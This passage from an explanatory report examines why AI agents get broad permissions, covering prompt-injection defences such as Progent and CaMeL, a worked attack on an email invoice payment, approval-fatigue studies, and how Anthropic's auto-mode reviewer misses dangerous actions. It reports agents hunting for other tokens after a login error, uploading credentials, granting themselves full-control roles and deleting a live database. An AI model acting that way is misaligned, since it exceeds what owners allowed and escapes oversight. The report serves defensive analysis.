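| MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more time, confirmation rate of 18–60% |
| SEAgent | 39.1% and 0% | 73.0% and 68.3% of tool calls correct, on another benchmark | Labels for every tool |
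| CaMeL, developers' test | No successful attacks with it | 84% and 77% | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| CaMeL in agent teams | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on another benchmark | Documented output formats |

Progent looks best here, but its main tests used GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the study of agent teams. How much any of these systems helps depends on how often attacks succeed without it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. On these figures alone, an owner using either of the newer models would have little reason to give up 13 points of task completion.

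Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that conclusion, because the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks and adaptive attackers do better.

The same warning applies to the defences. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of twelve earlier defences, such as filters and special training. The original tests of most of them had found near-zero attack success, but attacks designed for each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Controls outside the model should be harder to defeat, because persuading the model does not change what the controls allow. Few researchers have tested this, and the rerun of Progent is a small start.

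### Paying an invoice that arrives by email

Suppose an owner asks an agent that can read mail, send mail and make bank payments to pay this month's plumbing invoice, which came by email. In one attack, the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In another, an attacker has broken into the plumber's mailbox and sent a convincing invoice with a different account number.

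With Progent, the first policy might allow the agent only to search for mail from the plumber. When the agent finds an invoice for £480, the policy model proposes allowing one payment of £480 to the account listed on it. This expands the policy, so the owner has to approve it. Forwarding the inbox would need another expansion, which should look strange to an owner who only wanted to pay a bill.

The false invoice is harder to catch because only the account number in the approval request is wrong, and the owner has to compare that number with an earlier bill to notice. The result could be worse if the first policy had allowed payments to any account because the number was not yet known. Limiting payments to the attacker's account would then count as narrowing the policy, and Progent would apply the change without the owner's approval.

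With CaMeL, the planning model writes a program that finds the plumber's latest invoice, gets the amount and account number from the reading model, and makes the payment. The hidden instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for sending mail. But the program would still pay the false invoice. To prevent this, the developer needs a rule that account numbers must come from the owner's saved payees, not from an email. CaMeL can enforce such a rule because it records the source of each value. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such rules.

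| Situation | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to forward the inbox | Fails if the owner refuses the extra permission | Fails because the program has no such step |
| False account number | Works unless the owner notices | Works unless a rule checks the number's source |
| Genuine invoice is behind a link | Owner can approve the extra step | Task fails unless the program includes this step |

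If the payment tool is labeled sensitive, SEAgent's rule against sensitive actions that follow from outside content would block the payment even when it is genuine. That is safe, but the owner then has to pay the plumber by hand.

A narrower payment tool would block payment of the false invoice under any of these designs. It could pay only saved payees, up to a monthly limit, and the owner would have to add each new supplier. Developers usually have to build such limits themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common software for building agents and found that it controls which tools an agent may use but does not, by default, authorise each call.

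### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege for agents whose needs keep changing. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others within limits its owner has set. Each borrowed permission expires after a fixed time and uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. Before choosing how to do a task, the agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use, and it can save budget by returning a permission early. The agent can never hold some combinations, such as the three properties in the Rule of Two, however much budget it has.

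The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The total is multiplied by 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties (*φ* = 1/3) and 3 when it has two. Repeated requests raise the price further.

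Suppose a coding agent that has read public issues needs to fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent held both permissions for 20 minutes, it would use 240 units. If it instead read first, took write access for six of those minutes and then returned it, it would use 93.

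In a second example, a hostile instruction makes the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private repositories, but the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. Ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The ban on the forbidden combination blocks publication throughout. This ban provides most of the protection here, because reading eight repositories takes seconds and the budget alone would not have stopped the agent from sending them out.

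These examples come from a simulation with prices that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration, and nobody has yet tested the idea on real agents. Models may ignore the prices, or save budget by leaving tasks unfinished. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work, although the owner could then approve a larger budget.

Elastic least privilege does not remove the problem of model-written policies either. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose the labels that mark tools as sensitive or able to communicate outward, and other software could check them. If the check misses a wrong label, the agent may be able to acquire a forbidden combination. The system also has to control every credential the agent can reach. If the owner leaves a broad GitHub token in a file the agent can open, the agent can use it without drawing on the budget.

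## Why do users and administrators leave access broad?

Owners could already use several of these controls, such as read-only tokens and sandboxes, but many leave access broad because narrowing it takes effort. An agent with narrow permissions may fail or stop to ask mid-task, whereas unused permissions usually cause no trouble that anyone notices. Approval prompts could make up for broad access, but people accept nearly all of them.

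### Convenience and changing tasks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the options for users of its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, the agent asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could avoid many of these interruptions with a sandbox, but they had to configure it for each new capability. They could also turn off all permission checks, which required no upkeep but left them unprotected.

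Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

The survey suggests that most respondents want to limit what agents can access. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear limits, and 58.9% said they would never let an agent into their email or other personal information. But these were software practitioners, who can often do their work without connecting a mailbox. Someone who wants an agent to answer email has to connect one, and may have to accept whatever permissions the connector requests. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised only read access but also requested permission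 to delete.

Owners who grant an agent access for whatever they might ask it to do later are following a habit from ordinary cloud software. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* describes services that request every permission they might ever use, to avoid having to request more later. A general-purpose agent might use many more permissions than these services.

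### Unused permissions before AI agents

Excessive permissions were common before language models had shell access. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) analysed 447,238 automation scripts from 213,854 GitHub repositories and found that 99.8% could change the repository's code, although most such scripts only need to read it.

This figure mostly reflects a default setting. GitHub gave every script write access unless a developer restricted it, even if the script only ran when someone posted a comment. GitLab, a rival service, did not give scripts write access to the projects it hosted, so developers who needed it had to set up a key. The 99.8% shows that almost nobody changed GitHub's setting, not that developers considered the risk and accepted it. A safer default could have narrowed access for hundreds of thousands of scripts at once.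 AWS's AgentCore agents similarly had a broad default role.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that cloud identities, meaning the accounts of people and programs, used only 1% of the permissions they held. The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments.

The figure is so low partly because over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the past 90 days, and more than half were "super admins" with access to everything. The big cloud platforms have over 40,000 permissions between them, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would be using about 1% of them. Companies could not safely remove the other 99% without checking, because people need some permissions only in an emergency or once a year.

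Microsoft also sold a product for trimming permissions, and the companies it assessed may not be typical. But other vendor figures are similarly low. The security company Permiso found in 2022 that users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions, according to Dark Reading. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of theirs.

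Parkinson and colleagues suggest that excess access persists because the people who hold it never use most of it. An unused permission produces no error messages or complaints. Before removing it, an administrator has to work out whether anything depends on it, and will quickly hear complaints if they get this wrong.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts according to a March 2026 post by Anthropic, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone do not prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

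Many users reduce the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

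Automatic approval also grows with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

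Interrupting an agent is a weak replacement for limiting its access. Users most often interrupted to provide technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Users also can't interrupt an agent until it has started, which is too late if it has already sent an email.

Many developers also say they approve agents' actions without close review. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The seven included reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet.

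Reviewing code carefully made little difference to how closely developers checked their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some actions without a close look. The rate was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

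Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the surveys give little reason to expect that warning people about the risks will make them read prompts.

### Why more prompts can mean less oversight

When almost every request is harmless, approving is almost always the right response, so people stop reading the requests. This is called approval fatigue. A dangerous request then looks like all the others, and people approve it too.

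Anthropic tested whether users reject dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. This objection applies less to the decline during a session, because the stakes did not change.

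Some approval prompts are also hard to judge, even for users who read them. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and listed user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

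Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data).

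| Who decides | Prompts per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection, mainly because they set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when the agent asked. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

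Fatigue can't explain this result, since the group with the most prompts was the strictest. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that any request that still reached them was acceptable, but Yan did not test this. Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not mentioned but many travellers would welcome.

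### Automated checks that replace the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, software reviews the agent's actions, and the user sees a prompt only in some cases.

The first check scans tool output, such as web pages and files, for attempts to hijack the agent. If something looks suspicious, the software adds a warning before the agent reads the text. The second check uses a model to review the agent's actions. Reading files and editing project files need no review, but shell commands and web requests do. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the review, and hostile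 text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewing model directly.

The review begins with a quick pass that stops any doubtful action, followed by a slower pass that reconsiders the stopped actions. In Anthropic's tests in March, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, it also raised the share of dangerous actions allowed through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

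When the system blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic ran the study and benefits from the result, but the set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

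Auto mode's benefit against prompt injection is harder to see. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts on Anthropic's models succeeded with auto mode on. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with all permission checks off, so auto mode could reduce it very little. A similar check in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

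Anthropic compares auto mode with typical users, who click through prompts, and still recommends that people review changes to important systems themselves. Auto mode suspends the broadest of the user's "always allow" rules but leaves the agent's shell and credentials in place, so an owner who relies on it is trusting one model to judge another.

### What agents change

People rarely use excess permissions by accident. An accountant whose login can delete a database has no reason to delete it and may not know that the login allows it. An attacker could always steal the login, but if an agent with the same login reads untrusted text, the attacker can also misuse the login through the agent.

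An agent may also use idle access when no attacker is involved. In one incident that Anthropic logged among its own staff, an agent met a login error and began searching settings files and environment variables for other tokens it could use. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A person might have asked a colleague for access instead. These incidents were selected, so they don't show how often agents do this, but they fit Yang and colleagues' finding that many models switch to a more powerful tool after a temporary error.

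Agents can also create excess permissions. In one case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the change. Otherwise, the role might have stayed in place for years, because it would have given the employee all the access they asked for.

Microsoft's standard advice is to base permissions on past activity and remove those an account has not used. This suits an agent with one fixed job, such as Cline's issue agent, but works less well for a personal assistant, because the next request may require a permission the assistant has not used for three months.

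Long periods without trouble also give owners little reason to check their agents' permissions. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Many of those would have been intended, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic could see each call only in isolation, so it might have missed harm that built up over several steps.

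### Confidence and practice in large organisations

In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (September 2026) reported on a survey by Enterprise Management Associates, an IT research firm. Ninety-four per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. So at least 61% had this confidence without granting the least-privilege access that would justify it.

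Some of them may believe that their agents need broad access. EMA's Christopher Steffen offers another explanation, that most organisations trust their policies but do not enforce them. The 94% also combines people who were "very" confident with those who were only "somewhat" confident and may have had doubts.

The 65% in the headline combines, according to TechInformed, 29% who reported a measurable impact and 36% who caught a near miss before it did material harm. The survey did not separate impacts by severity, so a small embarrassment and a large data leak could count the same. Just over a third knew of no such action, but 47% of respondents lacked an automated central inventory of their agents, so some of them could have missed one.

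EMA prepared the research for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents and so benefits if companies worry about them. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the 202 respondents were IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Of these respondents, 71% worked for organisations headquartered in North America, according to TechInformed. The results are weak evidence about small firms or people running OpenClaw at home. However, the gap between 94% and 32.7% is too large to be due to sampling chance, and few security leaders would want to understate their own controls.

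In the same survey, 19% of respondents said they had indefinitely paused most of their pilot projects before they reached production, and 12% said they had dropped most of theirs. Cequence presents this as 31% of all pilots, but the figures are shares of respondents. Mascellino reports that many of the agents in these pilots had credentials and access to live systems that nobody removed.

### Agents that nobody approved

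Administrators cannot narrow the access of an agent they don't know about. Employees can install agents themselves, often for the same reasons people use them at home, and connect them using their own logins. Each agent then has whatever access the employee has.

In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with 418 responses, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Token Security, a vendor in this field, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Another department may have approved some of the unknown agents without telling the security team.

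In another Cloud Security Alliance report, 54% of organisations said they had between 1 and 100 unapproved agents. That range does not distinguish a company with one forgotten experiment from a company with dozens of agents reading its mail. Ownership was often unclear too, with only 15% of respondents saying that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

A ban might reduce installations, but it could also lead employees to hide the agents they keep. An approved agent with a limited account would give them a reason to disclose those agents, provided it was useful enough to replace them. The company would still have to remove that account when the work ended. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 68% of organisations review their agents' permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring an agent.

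## Does competition keep these setups in place?

A company that gives an agent broad access benefits immediately, while a serious loss is unlikely in any one year and may fall partly on other people. If its rivals grant broad access, a company that waits may also fear losing customers. This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that pressure from rivals plays a role, and access is also broad where there is no competition. Most official guidance on agents is voluntary, so it does little to change these incentives.

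### The argument in numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to give an agent broad access for a year. In invented units of money, broad access saves the company 10 in staff time and exposes it to an expected loss (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability) of 4. Customers and other outsiders have an expected loss of 8, perhaps because the agent can read messages they sent to the company. The company grants the access because it expects to gain 10 − 4 = 6, although the combined result for the company and outsiders is 10 − 4 − 8 = −2.

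The company may not notice its own share of the risk. An expected loss of 4 could be a 1% chance each year of losing 400. The company would then have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss (0.99^10), in which case its accounts would show only the savings.

It could also choose narrower access. Suppose that saves less but is much safer, especially for outsiders.

| Choice | Saving | Company's expected loss | Others' expected loss | Result for the company | Total |
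|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow access | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Broad access | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

Narrow access has the best total for the company and everyone else combined, but the company still does slightly better with broad access because other people bear most of the loss. A monopoly would make the same choice for the same reason.

Competition matters when a company would otherwise prefer narrow access. Suppose its own expected loss from broad access is 7 instead of 4, so it ends up with 3 under broad access and 5 under narrow access. Suppose also that it has a rival in the same position. If only one of them chooses broad access, its faster service takes customers worth 3 from the other. The table shows what the company ends up with.

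| | Rival chooses narrow | Rival chooses broad |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses narrow | 5 | 2 |
| Company chooses broad | 6 | 3 |

The company is better off with broad access whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both end up with a payoff of 3 when they could have had 5. Both would benefit from an enforced rule to keep access narrow, but a voluntary rule would not help because each would gain by ignoring it. If the problem is instead harm to outsiders, the remedy is to make the company pay for it.

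### Normalization of deviance

A company may also keep access broad because its staff no longer see it as a risk. The security researcher Johann Rehberger called this the "normalization of deviance" in AI in a December 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his main argument, which is that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Rehberger argues that because things usually go well, companies relax or drop human oversight and mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

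The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed, and hot gas had already eroded such seals on earlier flights. Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalization of Deviance* summarises Vaughan's 1996 book, in which the erosion began as an anomaly and became routine through small accommodations that each seemed reasonable.

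Vaughan rejected the view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Her explanation differs from the numerical example, where the company knows the risk and accepts it because it calculates that doing so is worthwhile. The two can combine, since pressure to launch on time influenced what NASA came to regard as acceptable.

The comparison fits approval prompts quite well, since Claude Code users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. It fits default settings less well, because an OpenClaw owner who has never turned on the sandbox has not drifted from a stricter practice.

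NASA also recovered the boosters after each flight and could see the damage, whereas an agent's owner may never learn of a near miss. An attacker can study an agent and choose when to strike, so a period without incidents is even weaker evidence that the agent is safe. On the other hand, NASA kept flying with the same basic joint design, while many newer models resist attacks much better than older ones, and some owners may have relaxed oversight in response.

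### OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, is a useful test of the competitive argument because its developers wanted to make it easier to install. According to its announcement, OpenClaw cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial set-up so that people could start talking to their agent sooner. Set-up now begins by scanning the computer for AI accounts and keys the owner already has, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. Version 2.0 still leaves the sandbox off by default.

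This could be a response to competition. TechSpot reports that rivals had copied the idea in products such as ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout, and that most people had moved on to them. A project losing users has good reason to remove steps from its set-up and avoid a default that could make tasks fail.

But the sandbox was already optional in OpenClaw's documentation before 2.0, so this competition cannot have created the default. At most, it may have discouraged the developers from changing that default. OpenClaw also says it is not selling anything, so it has no sales to lose, and the project moved to a non-profit foundation in July. A free project can still compete for users and contributors, however, and OpenClaw is supported by OpenAI, which does have products to sell.

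TechSpot's account also suggests that some users will switch to an agent that can do less. It describes people leaving OpenClaw for agents that "do 80% of this inside an app they already pay for". The 80% is a figure of speech, and the other agents may have broad access too, but convenience seems to have mattered more to these users than a full set of capabilities.

Version 2.0 also improved security. It blocks network installations that would expose OpenClaw without a login, keeps credentials out of the chat history and the model's input, and cancels one-time approvals when an automated task changes its behaviour. These protections rarely interfere with the owner's work, whereas a sandbox can prevent the agent from doing what the owner asked. Developers competing for users would probably make these choices, but so would developers with no rivals who wanted their software to work.

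The announcement's example of a useful agent watches one inbox for emails from a child's school and sends the parent a Telegram message when something important arrives. It would need only a token for reading that inbox and permission to message one person. TechSpot found that the remaining users mostly gave their agents similarly modest jobs. These owners would lose little if the shell were off by default, so the benefits of broad access do little to explain why their agents have it.

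### Companies that banned OpenClaw

Three large South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, banned OpenClaw in February, according to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. ClawDocs' *Security Overview* reports that the research firm Gartner called OpenClaw an "unacceptable cybersecurity risk" and recommended that companies block downloads.

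Technology companies' bans on OpenClaw show that fear of falling behind does not always outweigh security. If it did, these companies would be among the last to ban a popular new tool. Naver and Kakao compete with each other, and because both banned OpenClaw, neither could use it to get ahead. Each may therefore have given up less than if it had banned the tool alone. However, a company that bans OpenClaw can still give another agent broad access, so the bans are weak evidence of restraint in general.

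Bans and approval rules also don't stop every employee. According to ClawDocs, Token Security found that 22% of its business customers had unauthorised OpenClaw installations, and Noma Security found that 53% of its business customers had given OpenClaw privileged access in a single weekend. Both companies sell security for AI agents, and ClawDocs gives only the headline figures, which measure different things. Still, few companies change how they compete over a weekend, so such a rapid spread suggests that individual employees wanted to try the software or save themselves some work.

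### Subsidies and warnings in China

Competition between local governments is better documented. In March 2026, six Chinese districts published draft support packages for OpenClaw within one week (Cheng, 2026, *China's OpenClaw push*). Longgang, in Shenzhen, was the first. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* describes its plan to pay up to 40% of a company's investment in an agent project and to invest up to 10 million yuan in selected companies. KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* puts the annual limit on the subsidies at 2 million yuan. The district also hosted a conference where engineers installed OpenClaw for visitors for free.

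Hefei offered projects up to 10 million yuan (about $1.45 million), according to Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*. Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan.

During the same weeks, central authorities were urging caution. China's ministry-affiliated National Vulnerability Database issued guidance on OpenClaw's security risks on 11 March. China Policy also reports that government agencies and state-owned companies had been warned against installing the software on work devices. But China had no unified national policy, and a state-backed computing platform was offering each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens.

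A subsidy increases a company's gain from using an agent and leaves the expected losses unchanged. Cheng argues that districts, which once competed over companies and jobs, have begun to compete over how many agents are running and how much computing power those agents use. A district that measures success this way has little reason to discourage a risky installation.

Many of the companies the districts hope to attract are "one-person companies", whose founders use agents instead of staff. A founder working alone has no security team to set narrow permissions. The founder may also have too little money to compensate customers after a large theft, so the customers would bear more of the loss.

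However, the districts were competing to increase agent use, and an agent with read-only access could presumably qualify for support just as one with full shell access could. The figures were also upper limits in drafts, and Longgang's draft was open for comment until 6 April, according to teiss' *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "Government Lobster" agent that runs inside a government network and uses its existing cloud security. That description comes from the supplier, but it suggests that officials can promote agents while still limiting them somewhat.

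### Pressure, habit and poor tools

Analysts often say companies are in a race. Forrester's *What If AI Is Just Simply The Latest Tech Evolution, Nothing More?* portrays every company as sprinting and warns that "when everyone feels behind at the same time, discipline disappears". This is an analyst's opinion about AI in general, so it provides little evidence about why a particular agent has access to a particular mailbox.

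Many companies seem to have been in less of a hurry. In Deloitte's *Tech trends 2026*, only 11% of surveyed organisations had agents in production, and the obstacles included old computer systems and inadequate governance. Other surveys found much wider use, perhaps because they counted any AI tool that could act on its own. Companies without agents in production can still have risky access in place, since agents in abandoned pilots often keep their credentials.

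Companies can also become more careful after something goes wrong. According to an article published by INFORMS (2026), an association for operations research and analytics, "Replit" became shorthand among product teams for a list of requirements after Replit's agent deleted a live database. The list included sandboxes, least privilege and explicit approval for destructive actions. This account is one person's recollection, and teams can ask for a control without using it, but it counts against the idea that companies keep drifting towards weaker oversight.

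Poor tools for controlling agents may explain much of the remaining problem. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* reports that 63% of organisations could not limit AI agents to a particular purpose, 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent and 55% could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from alarming figures. If the figures are roughly right, many companies wanting to enforce narrow access could not do so.

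Habit is another possible cause, and it long predates agents. *Normalization of deviance* (Luu, 2015) gives anecdotes from the software engineer Dan Luu's career in which staff at technology companies saw nothing odd about practices that shocked outsiders. Automation scripts on GitHub and cloud accounts also had many unused permissions before agents became common. A company does not lose customers to rivals by leaving an unused permission in place.

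A home user who runs OpenClaw to sort family email has no competitors but often gives it the same access as a business would. Habit, default settings and the effort of restricting access are therefore enough to produce broad access. Competition may still influence which defaults a vendor chooses, because customers notice failed tasks more readily than security. But it does not force every vendor to choose broad defaults. GitLab, for example, gave scripts narrower access while competing with GitHub.

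To show that competition itself affects permissions, researchers would need to compare similar companies under different amounts of pressure, or check whether a company widens its agents' permissions after a rival launches a product. Surveys of whether executives feel pressure cannot show this, because an executive may feel pressure to buy an agent and still give it a read-only token.

### Could broad access be a reasonable choice?

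In the numerical example, whether broad access does more harm than good depends on the size of the losses. With a saving of 10 and an expected loss to the company of 4, the total is negative only if the expected loss to outsiders is more than 6. If the two losses were 0.5 and 1, broad access would have a net benefit of 8.5 for the company and outsiders combined. Nobody has measured either loss for real agents.

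Confirmed losses have been few, and some incidents linked to OpenClaw did not involve an agent's permissions. For example, ClawDocs lists a $16 million cryptocurrency scam in which criminals took over social media accounts while the project was changing its name. A company that uses a recent model, sees few successful attacks anywhere and saves many hours of work could reasonably conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk. Willison worried in December 2025 that nobody would take prompt injection seriously without a headline-grabbing example of real economic harm, but the lack of one could also mean that the harm was small.

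The usual reply is that a rare, large loss could outweigh years of savings, and experience is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a company has run 20 similar agents for a year without a loss. If each agent had a 14% yearly chance of causing one, independently of the others, the company would have about a 5% chance of seeing none. The company would need about 300 agent-years without a loss to rule out a 1% yearly risk per agent with 95% confidence. Even that would be too few if the agents shared a model and software, because one attack could compromise them all.

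The Cline incident is a better reason for concern than these calculations. The confirmed damage was small largely because the attacker used the stolen token to distribute legitimate software rather than a password stealer. Counting only confirmed losses makes the incident look minor, although the agent's access had made a major one possible.

This reply is also limited, because almost any technology could cause a rare disaster, and that possibility alone can't settle how much convenience an owner should give up. The decision also depends on how useful the access is. Cline's issue agent did not need shell access, so even a small chance of a serious loss was enough reason to remove that access. The owner of a personal assistant that handles different tasks every day gives up more by narrowing its access, so the decision depends much more on probabilities that nobody knows.

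### Official guidance is voluntary

Governments could change these incentives, but their main publications on agents are recommendations. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access" and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most mailboxes contain something sensitive, so an organisation that took this advice literally could hardly use a mail assistant.

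The agencies' guidance includes an invented case in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The case presents convenience as reason enough for the broad access and involves no pressure from a rival.

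The agencies also recommend that companies widen an agent's access in stages and stop agents from changing their own privileges. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage in which they tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. A company that fears losing customers to a faster rival may find this advice hard to follow, and the guidance sets no penalty for ignoring it. A recommendation alone creates no legal duty, although Kiteworks writes that the guidance turns missing controls into a "compliance gap".

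The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice for individuals in August, after an agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. In October, American agencies published recommendations on sandboxes for developers that test advanced models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) notes that these are voluntary too. Because they are aimed at AI developers, they would not affect a company that connects a finished agent to its mail.

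NIST, the American standards agency, began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. The initiative includes voluntary guidelines, industry-led standards, and research into how agents prove their identity. Its aims include wide adoption of agents and American dominance in the technology, so it is not meant to slow companies down. The National Law Review interprets "industry-led" as a sign that NIST intends to coordinate companies rather than issue mandates.

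Much of this work is at an early stage. In late October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on agents' identities and permissions. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. Shared definitions are useful, but they don't make anyone narrow an agent's access. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's approach leaves victims exposed.

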